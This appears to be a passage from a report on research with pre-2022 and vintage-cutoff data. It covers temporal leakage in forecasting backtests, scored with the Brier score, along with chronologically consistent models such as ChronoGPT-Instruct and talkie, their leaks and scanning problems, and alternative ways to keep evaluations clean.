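Pre-2022 data can replace some of what researchers have lost. Survey answers from 2019 show what people thought in 2019, and pre-2022 essays show how students wrote without AI. Both are also useful for comparison with newer text. If answers to an open-ended question become much longer and more alike after 2022, AI use is one obvious possible cause.

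Archives cannot show what people think now, though. Voters change their minds, new words spread, and a survey from 2019 doesn't cover how people feel about chatbots at work. Differences between old and new answers are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect both respondents' use of AI and real changes of opinion. Interviews in person or by telephone can help separate the two, since it is harder to consult a chatbot during a conversation.

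### Forecasting events that have already happened

Researchers can test how well a model predicts the future by asking it about coming events and waiting for the outcomes. Backtesting, which asks about a past event as though it had not yet happened, is quicker. However, the model may have already read about the outcome, a problem called temporal leakage. A news report from 2024 can invalidate a forecast dated 2023 in this way, whether a human or an AI wrote the report.

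A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, where a lower number is better:

error = (forecast probability − outcome)², with an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

Zhang and Stadie modelled leakage as a shift in the forecast towards the true outcome. If an event happened and a model would have given it a 40% chance without leakage, leakage would raise the forecast above 40%.

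| Pull towards the true outcome | Forecast | Error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.36 | None |
| 30% | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Because the error is squared, a forecaster that vaguely remembers the outcome gets much of the benefit of knowing it. Leakage also distorts scores most on surprising events, since a forecaster without leaked information would have got those badly wrong.

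Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens, which included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's reports gave the real outcomes. A single report with the outcome lowered the average error by about 0.01, and 64 reports lowered it by 0.063. On the hardest questions, the effect was smaller than the formula predicted.

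Auditors usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can flag a model that has no leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have read the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061, because their general knowledge was more current for those dates. Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone can't distinguish leakage from more current knowledge, no matter how many questions a test contains.

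An outside reference can help detect leakage. ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, keeps forecasts that models made before the events took place. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's later answers with archived forecasts by two earlier GPT-5 models. GPT-5.5's advantage in error was 0.078 greater for events just before its December 2025 cutoff than for events just after it, which suggests leakage. Answering 50% to every question gives an error of 0.25. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, inconclusive result. Like old web snapshots, the archived forecasts are valuable because they predate what could contaminate them.

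### Models that stop at a fixed date

Another solution is to train a model that has never seen later text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe a series of models, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with a cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the base models on dated web snapshots, news and scientific papers, and left out everything after the cutoff.

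To check for leaks, the team listed three successive US presidents with the years they took office and asked each model to name the next one. No model gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff. However, the models got only 67 of 83 earlier cases right, though they should have known those answers. The test also covers only six elections and could easily miss leaks about anything else.

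These models are also much weaker than ordinary ones. Their base model was trained on 70 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the text used for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an older model of similar size. In head-to-head comparisons of answers with Qwen, the 1999 version won 12.6% of the time and the 2024 version won 16.8%.

A weak model with no knowledge of later events can still be useful. Songrun He and colleagues used one to pick shares from news headlines dated 2007 to 2023. It achieved a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.95, against 1.76 for an ordinary model. At least 54% of the ordinary model's apparent success therefore doesn't depend on later knowledge. Nobody can say how much of the remaining 46% came from leakage and how much from the ordinary model's greater ability.

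The ChronoGPT-Instruct models were trained partly on AI writing, despite their early cutoffs. GPT-3 generated 67,136 of the roughly 425,000 examples used to teach them to follow instructions, and GPT-4.1 screened all the examples for anything that would have been unknown before 2000. The models may be good enough for a study of share prices, but they can't be used as examples of how an assistant behaves without AI influence.

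A strong model trained only on pre-2022 text could be tested on nearly five years of events with known outcomes. The tests would show what a model of that design can predict from old text. They couldn't show how well a current commercial model forecasts, because the pre-2022 model's knowledge would be far out of date by 2026.

### Talkie, a model from 1930

The largest experiment with an early cutoff is talkie, a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States. The 1913 model built by Luo and colleagues has about half as many parameters and a fifth as much training text.

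Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design and the same amount of computing power on FineWeb, the modern web corpus. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie was clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Many of those questions required knowledge newer than talkie's training text, as a question about the structure of DNA, discovered in 1953, would. Removing these questions roughly halved the gap. The team suspects that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

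In a coding test, the researchers showed talkie some short programs in Python, a language first released in 1991, and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. Talkie did far worse than its twin, which was trained on plenty of code. Larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. All of talkie's correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

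With 100 attempts, a model could get a one-character change right by luck. But it could not have seen the exercises in its training text, because no book from 1930 contains Python exercises. If a much larger vintage model wrote longer programs, that would be strong evidence that models can learn a new skill from a few examples without having seen it in training.

Underwood and colleagues included both twins in *Chronologic*. For this part of the test, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the genuine old answer than to the wrong ones.

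| Type of question | Talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage to fit a setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Talkie had the best overall score of the seven openly available models in this comparison, though commercial models did better when they could write their own answers. Talkie's knowledge of the period probably explains much of its lead, but leakage may have contributed. Levine and colleagues built on the same Harvard collection that supplied many of the questions, and the check with missing names did not include talkie. A single leaked copy can also distort a test based on probabilities.

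### Talkie's leaks and bad scans

Later text got into talkie's training data, although the talkie announcement calls vintage models "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was president in 1936, one version named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The software the team used to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases let some through.

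Leaks like these matter more for forecasting than for the coding test. In another experiment, Levine and colleagues measured how predictable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Events after 1930 were less predictable, most clearly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the trend levelled off. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s would make those decades look more predictable than they were.

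Scanning does more damage to what the model learns. All of talkie's text came from paper, and the software that turns page images into text often garbles old print. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts, which the training text must not contain. They are developing their own transcription software. Web text from before 2022 doesn't need to be scanned, so a model with a 2021 cutoff would be much easier to train well.

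The chat version of talkie isn't free of AI influence either. The team began with question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version answered in lists after this process. The base model is therefore better suited to studying where an assistant's traits come from.

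The models are free to download under a permissive licence. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hoped the training data would also be released, since it is all out of copyright. In May the project's Hugging Face page offered both versions of talkie and the web-trained twin, but no dataset. Without the data, outsiders can't search for leaks or check whether a test question was in the corpus.

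The comparison between the twins also can't isolate the effect of AI text. They differ in period, subject matter and scan quality as well.

### Vintage models since talkie

The team hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026 and thought it could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. In September, the announcement still described the larger model as planned. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), published that month, counts talkie among the largest models with a historical cutoff.

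Other teams have made smaller vintage models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (October 2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion Polish words from before 1918 and models with 47 million to 349 million parameters. The largest was better than modern Polish models at predicting the vocabulary of the period and worse at predicting later words, as a vintage model should be. Training the whole set cost about $104, so a university department can afford a separate model for each period it studies, though models this small can't hold a useful conversation.

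### Other ways to keep a test clean

Most evaluations have alternatives to old text, each with its own weaknesses.

| Test material | Could the model have read it? | Could AI have written it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text from before 2022 | Very likely | Rarely | The model may know the answers |
| Unscanned text from before 2022 | Hardly ever | Rarely | Small, unrepresentative supply |
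| New private questions | Not before first use | Possibly | Someone has to keep replacing them |
| Events after training | No | Irrelevant to the outcome | Researchers have to wait |
| Writing under supervision | Not before first use | No, if supervision works | Cost and artificial conditions |

New private questions are usually the best choice for mathematics, programming and other subjects with checkable answers. Test writers may use a chatbot, provided somebody verifies the answers. The main risk is exposure when the questions pass through a company's servers or someone publishes them, so the test needs a steady supply of replacements.

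Questions about events after training are even safer from leakage, because the answers don't exist when training ends. They suit forecasting best. Each question works only until newer models train on text about the outcome. Models with later cutoffs also start with fresher knowledge, which makes it harder to compare models.

Supervised writing is the only option in the table that provides current human prose of known origin, and evaluations need so little text that it is affordable. The posts in *SlopShape* average 1,186 words, so 2,250 of them come to about 3.6 million tokens. At the earlier estimate of $33,000 per million tokens, a new set written under supervision would cost about $120,000. It would remove the gap of at least three and a half years between the human posts and the AI versions. But recruits in an exam room, with no internet access or colleagues to consult, don't write as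 a company's marketing staff do, so their posts might not be typical of what people now publish.
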